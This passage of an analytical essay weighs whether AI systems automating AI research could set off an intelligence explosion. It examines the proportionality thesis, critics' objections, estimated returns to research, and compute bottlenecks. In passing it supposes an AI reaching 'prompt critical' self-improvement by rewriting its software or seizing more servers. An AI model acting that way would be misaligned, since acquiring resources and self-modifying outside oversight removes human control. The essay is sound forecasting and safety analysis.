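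Given equal time, a designer twice as intelligent as another can build a system 2^(a/p) times as intelligent, so the thesis holds only if the exponent a is at least as large as p. With Naam's values, designers' output rises as fast as their intelligence, and the thesis fails only because the task gets harder even faster.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until superintelligence is reached, not for every possible mind. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, the thesis has to hold for 49 generations when each is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, or for seven when each is twice as intelligent.

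Chalmers sees several possible obstacles to systems designing ever more intelligent systems. Intelligence might have an upper limit, each gain might lead to a smaller one, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but replies that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. He therefore expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by significantly more than 10 per cent. He adds that designers can see the promise of a design very different from the existing one and move straight to it, so they are less likely to get stuck than if they could make only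 small changes.

The Turing example suggests that a is large somewhere near the top of the human range, but it is weak evidence for the thesis. Turing also had training, colleagues and a good choice of problem, so intelligence explains only part of the gap. A single invention also doesn't show how much harder the next one is. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad counts the thesis as one of two main arguments for a singularity and finds neither particularly strong.

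The AI researcher François Chollet uses great scientists to make the opposite point. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), quoted by the AI news site Mind Matters (2018), he writes that many of the most influential scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s, the same range as many mediocre scientists. Richard Feynman reported 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, 124. Chollet asks how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

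More than nine people in ten score below 124, so both men were still cleverer than most. Chollet's examples fit the idea that great science requires some intelligence, but that beyond a certain point other things matter more. But IQ ranks people and, like a chess rating, doesn't measure how much more intelligent a person with 170 is than one with 126, so neither the Turing example nor the Watson example can give a value for a.

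Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published a calculation for a much worse case, in which the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence and growth is barely more than linear. In the simplest version of that formula, a system at level 10 needs 24 units of time for its first tenfold rise and 147 for the next. If speed rose in proportion to intelligence, the two rises would take equally long. Nobody knows whether designing machines follows this pattern, as Princeton CITP acknowledges.

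In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers wrote that the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher proposed a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow.

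The parody copies Good's argument step for step, so any flaw in it must lie in its premises. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better will have pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, since the brain's limits may bring diminishing returns. AI designers might avoid this problem, because they can build a new brain instead of teaching an existing one.

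### Making other people smarter

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter* (2021), asks what recursive self-improvement would look like in people. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise a person's IQ from 300 to 350, and that person would then work out how to raise another's from 350 to 400. He argues that if intelligence worked like this, success should be common at lower IQs, where the task is easier. Many people have IQs of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them has raised someone's IQ from 70 to 100 or increased the intelligence of an animal.

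Human attempts to raise intelligence are a good test of the general claim that intelligent beings can make others more intelligent, and these attempts have mostly failed. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect, which Chalmers mentions in his reply. At that rate a population gains 30 points in a century, the distance from 70 to 100. But no clever individual designed this rise, so it does little to weaken Chiang's point.

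Chiang's test is weaker for AI. A brain comes with no design documents, a surgeon can't swap its parts, and nobody may run thousands of trial versions of a person. Engineers working on software face none of these limits. People have also built a long series of AI systems, each more capable than the last, which is the success at the low end that Chiang looked for. His example is evidence that brains are hard to improve from outside, but it is much weaker evidence that programs are.

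Chiang doesn't claim to have proved an intelligence explosion impossible, and doubts that anyone could. He compares himself to the critics of Anselm, the medieval theologian who tried to derive God's existence from a definition. Those critics don't have to show that there is no God, only that the definition is a poor reason to believe in one. Chiang likewise argues that defining an ultraintelligent machine gives no reason to think that people can build it. This objection is fair to Good's short passage but less fair to Chalmers, who argues separately that people could build such a machine, for example by improving a learning method that had already produced human-level AI.

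### Reinvestment and the growth of brains

Yudkowsky frames the question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how much each round adds to the system's ability to think.

He describes three positions, using k from the uranium pile as a metaphor. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. A system that invested 1,000 units of work would gain 6.91 units of performance, and reinvesting these would raise its gain to just 6.915. In the "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth, but no single system matters much. Hanson predicts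 that the economy would then take between a month and a year to double. In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1.

The pile also shows why the speed of each route matters. Its k was 1.0006 only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these, k would have been 0.9946. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if fast routes to improvement, such as rewriting its software or getting access to more servers, are enough to sustain its self-improvement without anyone having to build a chip factory.

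His evidence for the third position includes the argument from human evolution that the step to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. In a footnote, he calls this version "incredibly oversimplified" but says a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion.

This evidence bears only on the difficulty exponent p. Natural selection's design ability stayed constant as hominids got smarter, so its record cannot show how design ability rises with intelligence. It can show how much harder each step was than the last. Suppose that the two steps took equal time and that selection worked at a steady rate. If each step doubled intelligence, doublings were not getting harder and p was close to zero. If each step added the same number of points, p was about 1. The fossils give brain sizes and dates, but these do not settle which happened. Either would count against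 difficulty rising exponentially with intelligence, at least up to the human level.

Luck may also make the evolutionary record look more favorable than it should. Chalmers discusses an argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that the evolution of intelligence might be extraordinarily improbable. People would still find it in their own past, because only places where it happened have anyone to observe it. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses partly answers this objection, since our existence did not depend on it. But octopuses never went through anything like the last steps to *Homo sapiens*, which are the steps Yudkowsky's comparison uses.

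Yudkowsky's other piece of evidence is that people could not use the compounding gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could improve itself in these ways, so he concludes that its growth should be sharply above the human curve.

The premise is correct and important because it identifies a feedback loop that human history lacked. But the loop could speed up growth and still be too weak to sustain an acceleration.

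### Steady progress from growing inputs

Chollet reads the same history as evidence against an intelligence explosion. His 2017 essay treats civilisation as a system that has long been improving itself. Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes its claim that such systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, and so improve in a straight line or along an S-shaped curve that levels off. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

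Chollet supports this with the record of science in *The Singularity is not coming*, an earlier version of his argument on his website. He argues that scientific progress has been linear even though researchers build on past results and their number has grown exponentially. He concludes that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate on a fixed set of computers, and that with exponentially growing computing power it might manage linear progress or somewhat better. On the AI Podcast, he says the rising number of scientific papers is not a sign of acceleration, because it reflects how many people work on science and so measures the resources science uses.

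If Chollet is right about the shape of the record, no fixed value of a is large enough for machines to keep up at every level. Suppose that each new point of progress takes twice as much total work as the last. A machine at level 11 is 10 per cent more intelligent than one at level 10, so it does 10 per cent more work if a is 1 and 61 per cent more if a is 5. Both increases are smaller than the doubling required.

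The answer depends on what counts as a unit of progress. If research effort doubles every ten years and some technology also doubles every ten years, its progress is steady on a logarithmic scale and the return to research is 1. If the technology doubles every five years, progress is still steady on that scale, but the return is 2 and an automated loop would accelerate. Chollet measures progress by the significance of discoveries, which has no agreed unit, so we can't use his observation to tell these cases from the one in the last paragraph. Crivello disputes the observation and thinks civilisation has already gone exponential.

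Yudkowsky's point about fixed brains also applies. Science gained more people over the centuries, but their brains stayed much the same, so its history provides little evidence about what happens when researchers think better. Chollet can reasonably answer that writing, mathematics and computers have made scientists far more capable than their brains alone would allow, and that progress stayed linear anyway. But then the historical record doesn't separate the effect of better thinkers from that of more thinkers.

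Yudkowsky answered the 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published his 2013 paper. He says he is judging Chollet's particular arguments, not trying to make the whole case for an explosion. One of those arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet infers that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence at particular tasks, such as being an octopus or being human. If so, there would be no particular reason to expect a mind that was better at one task to be better at designing minds.

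Yudkowsky replies with the example of predicting a coin toss. One method always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is perfect if the coin has that bias. Another, Laplace's rule, adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about two thirds, and it can learn any bias within a few hundred tosses. If the coin repeats a pattern of one head and two tails, a person can also notice the pattern, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

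Each of these predictors copes with more kinds of coin than the one before, and does only slightly worse on the simpler kinds. None beats chance on a perfectly random coin. The theorem averages over worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, but in the real world it is. Yudkowsky has the better argument here, because general ability comes in degrees and people walked on the Moon without having evolved there.

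Chollet also argues that much of human intelligence lies in culture, because children who grow up without human company never develop it. The MIRI reply counters with Go, where human skill draws on a vast store of past games. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from such games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero became far better than any person after three days of playing against itself, without learning from any human games. A machine can therefore surpass the skill that human culture has built up, at least in a game with exact rules and a winner in every match. But people designed AlphaGo Zero, so it does not show how much better a smarter system would be at designing its successor. Yudkowsky himself notes that nothing like a self-improving AI was involved.

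### Copies, speed and better thinking

A new AI system can do more research than the last if it needs less computing power, so that the same computers can run more copies of it. Chalmers calls rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers a "population explosion". A new system can also run faster, or think better, choosing more promising ideas and solving problems its predecessor could not. Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, but says the effects work well together. If each machine in Solomonoff's loop, where each round is shorter than the last, were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence would pass every finite level on the same date as speed.

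The doubters' arguments apply mostly to better thinking, and less to having more thinkers. Chiang himself writes that innovation needs people, "and the more the better", and that tools bring their real benefits when everyone has them. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, copying them could provide the number he thinks necessary, even if no copy were smarter than a good scientist.

Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so 300 copies of such a genius, each thinking 158 million times as fast as a person, could do that much thinking in a second. Chalmers says the being would be many levels beyond us, as we are beyond dogs if not beyond mice. He agrees with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to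 draw.

Copies and speed are easy to measure because both can be counted in multiples of the existing system. Doubling the number of computers doubles the number of copies, and so does halving the computation each copy needs. A mind running a hundred times as fast does a hundred years of thinking in a year. Copies and speed are not quite interchangeable, because copies interfere with each other and a faster mind still has to wait for its experiments, but researchers could measure how many extra copies are equivalent to a given increase in speed.

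Better thinking is not equivalent to a fixed number of extra copies of the old system. One copy of the new system may be worth one copy of the old on a routine task that the old system already does well, but there is no equivalent number for a problem that the old system could never solve, however many copies worked on it. The value of the improvement therefore depends on how much research is of each kind, which may change as the easy work runs out.

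Cunningham and colleagues write that scientists poorly understand both the returns to intelligence and how people and AI systems differ as researchers. They avoid part of the problem by estimating only one elasticity, the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. They have almost no evidence for its value. Studies of how much AI helps researchers don't report how much the AI improved in a form that would allow the calculation.

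### A price for quality

One rough price exists. Cunningham and colleagues model effective AI labour as:

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts relative to the number of copies. If γ is zero, greater capability adds nothing, and if it is 1, doubling capability is worth as much as doubling the number of copies. Estimates derived from earlier research put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, with capability measured as e^ECI.

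On that scale, one more ECI point multiplies effective labour by e^γ, which is between 1.16 and 1.35. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this estimate 100 copies of the newer model would do as much work as 116 to 135 copies of the older one.

An exponent of 0.15 looks small only because the scale is so steep, so the effect of doubling algorithmic efficiency is more informative. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, as Cunningham and colleagues report, a doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points. That would be as useful as running between 2 and 3.9 times as many copies.

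In Forethought's toy model, where efficiency gains only let systems run on less compute, doubling efficiency gives exactly twice as many copies. Putting the same doubling into a more capable system would therefore be at least about as good, and perhaps nearly twice as good. This agrees with Ord's view that models that count only extra copies give something of a lower bound.

These figures apply to AI labour, which is only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues reason that a company that spends efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to how strongly research responds to it. The effect of better AI on total research effort is then γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If that share were 10 per cent, one ECI point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to total research effort. It would add 16 to 35 per cent only if running AI were the whole cost of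 research. Almost no data exist on the actual share.

The estimate of γ has a weak basis. It comes from a 2023 report for Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on how developers can trade computation during training against computation when running the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues had to divide estimates from two studies, which used different tasks and different generations of models, and they say the result is out of date. Spending more computation on one answer also differs from putting another researcher on another project.

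The formula also works poorly when the gap between systems is large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, which implies under the formula that between 11 and 120 copies of the older model should match one copy of the newer one at research. That is hard to believe for any problem the older model could not solve in thousands of attempts. The formula assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower quality, so it probably undervalues better thinking wherever research depends on the hardest problems.

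The effect of extra capability on research productivity is also unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was much use to researchers. They suggest measuring the effect with a randomised trial. Such a trial could give similar research teams models that differ by a known number of ECI points and compare how much the teams achieve.

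## How fast improvements get harder to find: measured exponents

Nobody has a good measurement of how much design ability extra intelligence brings. There is a longer record of how fast improvements get harder to find, because decades of work on chips, crops and software have left data on both effort and results. Economists use these data to estimate the return to research, r, which is the number of doublings of the technology per doubling of total research. In the simple model, automated research accelerates if r is above 1.

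### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method divides the growth rate of the technology, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_L. It follows from Jones's equation in two lines. Dividing the equation by A gives the technology's growth rate, and if that rate is constant, L^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast:

g_A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

λ × g_L = β × g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_L

A technology that doubles every two years while research effort doubles every six has an r of 3.

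The result is exact only when growth is steady. Suppose a technology improves in exact proportion to the total research done on it, so that r is 1, and the field starts with 100 units of past research. Researchers do 1 unit of work in the first year and double their effort every year after that. In the fifth year, they raise the total from 115 to 131. The technology improves by 14 per cent while effort doubles, so the method gives an r of 0.19. In the tenth year, they raise the total from 611 to 1,123, and the method gives 0.88. The estimate approaches the true value only once new research outweighs the initial 100 units.

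The method can also overestimate r. If researchers did the same amount of research every year, the technology would still improve, but effort growth would be zero, so the estimate of r would be infinite.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend the method only for rough calculations. They show that it works well if effort rises throughout and λ is large, but can mislead if λ is small. With better data, they fit models that allow for random variation in progress. Fitting these models takes at least four measurements of the technology, because the equation has three unknowns (λ, β and δ). With fewer measurements, they combine the data with prior assumptions about the likely values of the unknowns.

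Even plentiful data may not separate λ from β, because when effort and technology both grow smoothly and exponentially, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated. Loops with the same ratio can accelerate at different rates, so historical data can suggest whether a loop would accelerate, but not how sharply.

### The American economy

The best-known measurements come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) covers the whole American economy, and also chips, crops and medicine. For the whole economy, they measure technology by total factor productivity, which is how much the country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They measure research effort by a rough number of researchers, calculated by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men.

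From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues report a β of about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data with a model that allows for random variation and got an r of about 0.25.

These values are far below the threshold. If λ is 1 and r is 0.25, each doubling of productivity takes sixteen times as much research as the last. If the number of automated researchers doubled every time productivity did, each productivity doubling would still take eight times as long as the one before.

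The low value of r depends on counting the right researchers, and the data give little support for the count. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, so they cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort had no effect on productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six. Research effort and productivity also rose so closely together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must believe it on other grounds.

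There are other grounds, since somebody had to invent the new technology, but they don't tell us which researchers to count. Guzey and colleagues (2021) had already argued that Bloom's findings change under other reasonable measures of effort, especially for chips. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out which research to count, because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

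Measuring the technology can be just as hard. One study found that China's productivity grew by 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004. Another found growth of about zero because it used a data series with higher Chinese output in 1978. Dividing by research effort would give a positive r for the first study and an r of about zero for the second.

### Thorstad's argument from falling research productivity

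In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad relies partly on Bloom's findings to argue that good ideas get harder to find, so it takes more and more research effort to keep a technology growing at the same rate. His examples are the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research and the fall in the number of new drugs per billion dollars. If AI research follows the same pattern, the effort a self-improving AI needs for each further gain will rise steeply, and its growth should slow down rather than explode.

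Thorstad is right that ideas got harder to find in these fields. But research productivity here is the technology's growth rate divided by the amount of research effort, so it falls whenever the technology keeps improving at a steady rate while research effort grows. The eighteenfold fall means only that effort grew eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. To find r, we also need to know how much the technology improved. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

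If chip capacity had doubled only once in those 43 years, again at a steady rate, research productivity would still have fallen eighteenfold, but r would be 0.24. The same fall in research productivity can therefore occur with r far above 1 or far below it. The fall shows that β is above zero, but a slowdown requires β to be larger than λ.

A statement by Cunningham and colleagues can cause the same confusion. Citing Bloom and colleagues, they write that the elasticity of new improvements to the existing level of technology is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That elasticity covers only the self-feedback loop. It equals 1 − β, so it is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find at all.

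Forethought cites similar hardware estimates from earlier work by its co-author Tom Davidson. Each time total spending on semiconductor research doubled, computing power per dollar doubled about seven times. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. Forethought warns that these figures may be too high, because factories also improved through practice and larger production volumes.

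Naam's example of Intel never took off, even though r is about 5 for chips, because better chips did little to increase the research effort. Intel's engineers had faster computers but still did most of the thinking themselves. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity rose about three million-fold, while research effort, measured in labour and money, rose eighteenfold. An r above 1 produces an acceleration only when the technology itself supplies the additional research.

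None of this shows that r is above 1 for AI. Thorstad could reply that the whole economy, at about 0.25, is a broader sample than the chip industry, and that people who expect an intelligence explosion should have to show that AI research is more like chips. His drug example is harder for either side to use, because it counts new drugs, while calculating r requires a measure of how good medicine is, on a scale where doubling is meaningful.

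### Chess programs, solvers and image recognition

Estimates for software are more relevant because an AI improving AI on a fixed set of computers would be improving software. Erdil and colleagues also studied several kinds of software, and Forethought lists their central estimates.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computation needed for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
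| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Efficiency of the solving programs | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Computation needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold) | Efficiency of the solving programs | 3.5 |

The chess figures come from Stockfish, a free, frequently updated program. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into savings of computation, which avoids the trouble with using ratings as a scale. They used the Stockfish project's own figures, in which doubling a computer's speed raises the rating by about 99 points. Progress was uneven, with a visible jump in 2020 when the developers introduced a neural network.

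The estimate for image recognition uses the number of authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) as the measure of research effort. Efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. The central estimate of r is 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4, so even this range includes values below the threshold.

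The choice of which authors to count affects r more than the range suggests. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow group of researchers in a new field can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. If the technology doubles every nine months, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.3 when the narrow group doubles every year and 4 when a broader group doubles every three years. Researchers trained in the broader field also bring ideas from it, so neither count is obviously right.

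Boolean satisfiability has the highest r in the table, although it is NP-complete and so among the hardest problems in NP. Researchers have repeatedly made its solvers faster without finding a method that is fast in every case. This counts against Naam's analogy, which infers that programs for a hard problem must be hard to improve.

Forethought also makes a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms, applied to very large problems, became 28 per cent more efficient each year. The number of American programmers rose about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of computer science degrees rose twenty to twenty-five-fold, or around 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought rightly advises taking this with "an especially large grain of salt", because most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm.

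### Forethought's range

From these estimates, Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software. It starts from the image recognition result, which covers only training efficiency, and raises it for two reasons. First, developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them better tools, which Forethought thinks could raise r by up to a factor of two. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in training computation each year, about as much as the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better training algorithms. Second, efficiency figures miss new capabilities, which might raise r by up to another factor of two.

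Counting more kinds of improvement raises the estimate of r, but the researchers who work on enhancements after training should then be counted too. If their number grew at the same rate as the number of other researchers, the growth of effort is unchanged and the higher r stands. But this kind of work was new, and their number may have grown much faster, in which case the upward correction to r is too large.

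Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing, and an automated research loop might have only a fixed amount. No data determine the size of this cut. The threshold of 1 is in the middle of the new range, in the sense that 0.5 is half of it and 2 is double it. Forethought gives a probability of 30 to 60 per cent that software progress would accelerate by itself if AI systems took over AI research, hardware stayed fixed and society did not intervene.

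Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of AI software takes a month. With an r of 0.5, the low end of the range, software is about 13 times as good after a year. With an r of 2, the high end, the model reaches its singularity in under three and a half months.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much the algorithmic efficiency of training grows each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect the published rates. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency had tripled every year in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated progress of 3.5 times a year for the whole process, including what developers do after pretraining. In a February 2026 essay, Ho estimated 10 times a year for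 the same process.

Ho's two figures cover different things, so the rise from 3 to 10 is not clear evidence of acceleration. The figures of 3.5 and 10, which cover the same thing, differ by a factor of almost three.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that pretraining efficiency rose by a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs and 2.5 a year for runs of the size that leading companies use.

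Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples every year. r is the logarithm of yearly progress divided by the logarithm of yearly effort growth, because these logarithms are the growth rates in Jones's equation. Progress of 2.5 times a year therefore gives an r of about 0.83, 3 times gives exactly 1, and 10 times gives about 2.1.

| Yearly progress | Source | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples | r if effort grows fivefold |
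|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | Ho (2026) | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.43 |

Small differences in the estimated rate of progress can change whether we expect an automated loop to speed up or slow down. If λ is 1 and effort triples each year, a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency implies that each doubling in the loop would take about 15 per cent longer than the last, while a 3.5-fold gain implies that each would take about 8 per cent less time. Researchers cannot yet measure efficiency accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

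The high figure for 2026 is especially hard to check. Since 2024, leading companies have released little information about the computation used to train their models, and efficiency is estimated by comparing what a model achieves with that computation. If analysts measured a tenfold gain in efficiency over a year but underestimated the newer model's training computation by half, the true gain would be fivefold, and r would fall from 2.1 to about 1.5.

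### What counts as research effort

The growth of effort is no better known. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 1.58 if we count only staff and assume they double each year, and 0.92 if we count only chips.

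Researchers and chips both contribute, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training leading models. If computing made up the other two thirds, and each year staff doubled and chips grew 3.3-fold, effort would grow about 2.8-fold a year and r would be 1.07. But nobody outside the companies knows the real shares. The staff figures also include salespeople and lawyers, whose numbers may have grown at a different rate from researchers'.

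Total spending has to be adjusted for prices before it can be used as a measure. Computation gets cheaper every year while researchers do not, and Cunningham and colleagues found no existing price index that fits this mixture. Erdil and colleagues point out that spending more can also raise the price of talent, so a company that doubles its budget may get far less than twice as much talent.

Rapid hiring can also make the calculated r too low. If a company triples its staff in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of its employees have been there for less than a year. If these newcomers do less useful research than their experienced colleagues, research effort grows more slowly than headcount while the company is speeding up its hiring.

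Counting the use of AI in research would instead lower the estimate of r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this made up 5 per cent of research spending on average over the period, then under the weighting of Cunningham and colleagues it would raise the growth rate of total effort by about 40 per cent. An r of 1 would then fall to about 0.7 unless progress sped up too. They leave it out because they think its share of spending is still low and because their figure for progress dates from 2024.

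### Growth in computing power

Even perfect data on staff and spending would not show whether researchers were responsible for the improvements. Computing power grew throughout the period, and some of what looks like algorithmic progress may have depended on that growth.

Analysts usually treat capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training computation, T. They know T, so they attribute to A any growth that T doesn't explain, much as economists calculate productivity as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach's results show conclusively that this model of capability is wrong, because new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones.

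To show what could follow, they give an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to the scale of the available computation, so capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T both rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 to a million under either model, so the historical record looks the same. But if T stays at 100, raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten under the usual model and leaves it unchanged under the alternative.

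If the alternative were even partly right, estimates of r from past data would be too high for a loop on fixed hardware. Forethought suggests this might happen because each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms at a scale nobody had tried before, where easy discoveries were still available. With fixed hardware, no new scales would open up, and the remaining ideas would get harder to find more quickly.

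But the pattern could also come from what researchers chose to work on. Companies expected to train larger models every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that made the most of a small training run. AIs doing research with a fixed set of computers would have a strong reason to look for them, as university laboratories do now. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible this way.

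One of their own figures gives this explanation some support. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year on what is now a very small run, well above the 1.5 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but many people have tried to match GPT-2 cheaply, and progress may be faster where people try harder. If so, the rate for small runs reflects how little effort went into them, and dividing it by the growth of the whole field's effort gives an r that is too low.

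## When computing power, data or human labour holds research back

Estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity, but AI research uses data, people's time, and computing power to run both AI researchers and experiments. Greater intelligence directly supplies only more and better thinking. If the other inputs stay fixed, each further gain in intelligence may add less to research than the last, in which case the design exponent a falls as intelligence rises. In such a loop, a could start above p and later fall below it.

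### Substitutes and complements

A taxi firm needs a car and a driver for each taxi on the road, so ten drivers with five cars can run only five taxis at a time. Economists call such inputs complements. Petrol and electric cars are substitutes, because the firm can carry the same passengers in either.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma, unrelated to Burtsev's σ), measures where a pair of inputs falls between these extremes. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages double relative to the price of computing, the firm will use four times as much computing per researcher if σ is 2, and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

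The table shows how much research gets done as AI multiplies the amount of thinking while computing power for experiments stays fixed. Thinking and computing start out equally important.

| Amount of thinking | Research if σ = 0.5 | Research if σ = 1 | Research if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Gain from 1 per cent more thinking, at 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
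| Gain from 1 per cent more thinking, at 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.97% |

All three cases look the same at the start. Once the amount of thinking has grown a thousandfold, adding more has almost no effect in one case and is almost fully effective in another.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what σ implies when AI systems can fully replace human researchers but run on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by the weight of thinking in research, so λ must be more than twice β if thinking and computing power have equal weights. If σ is below 1, the fixed computing power caps research effort, and progress accelerates for good only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible,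 because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

A σ slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large burst. Forethought's similarly titled research note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a σ of five sixths, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A month would then bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace. With equal weights, the cap on research effort is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 32 when it is five sixths and 512 when it is 0.9.

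### Whether researchers can replace experiments

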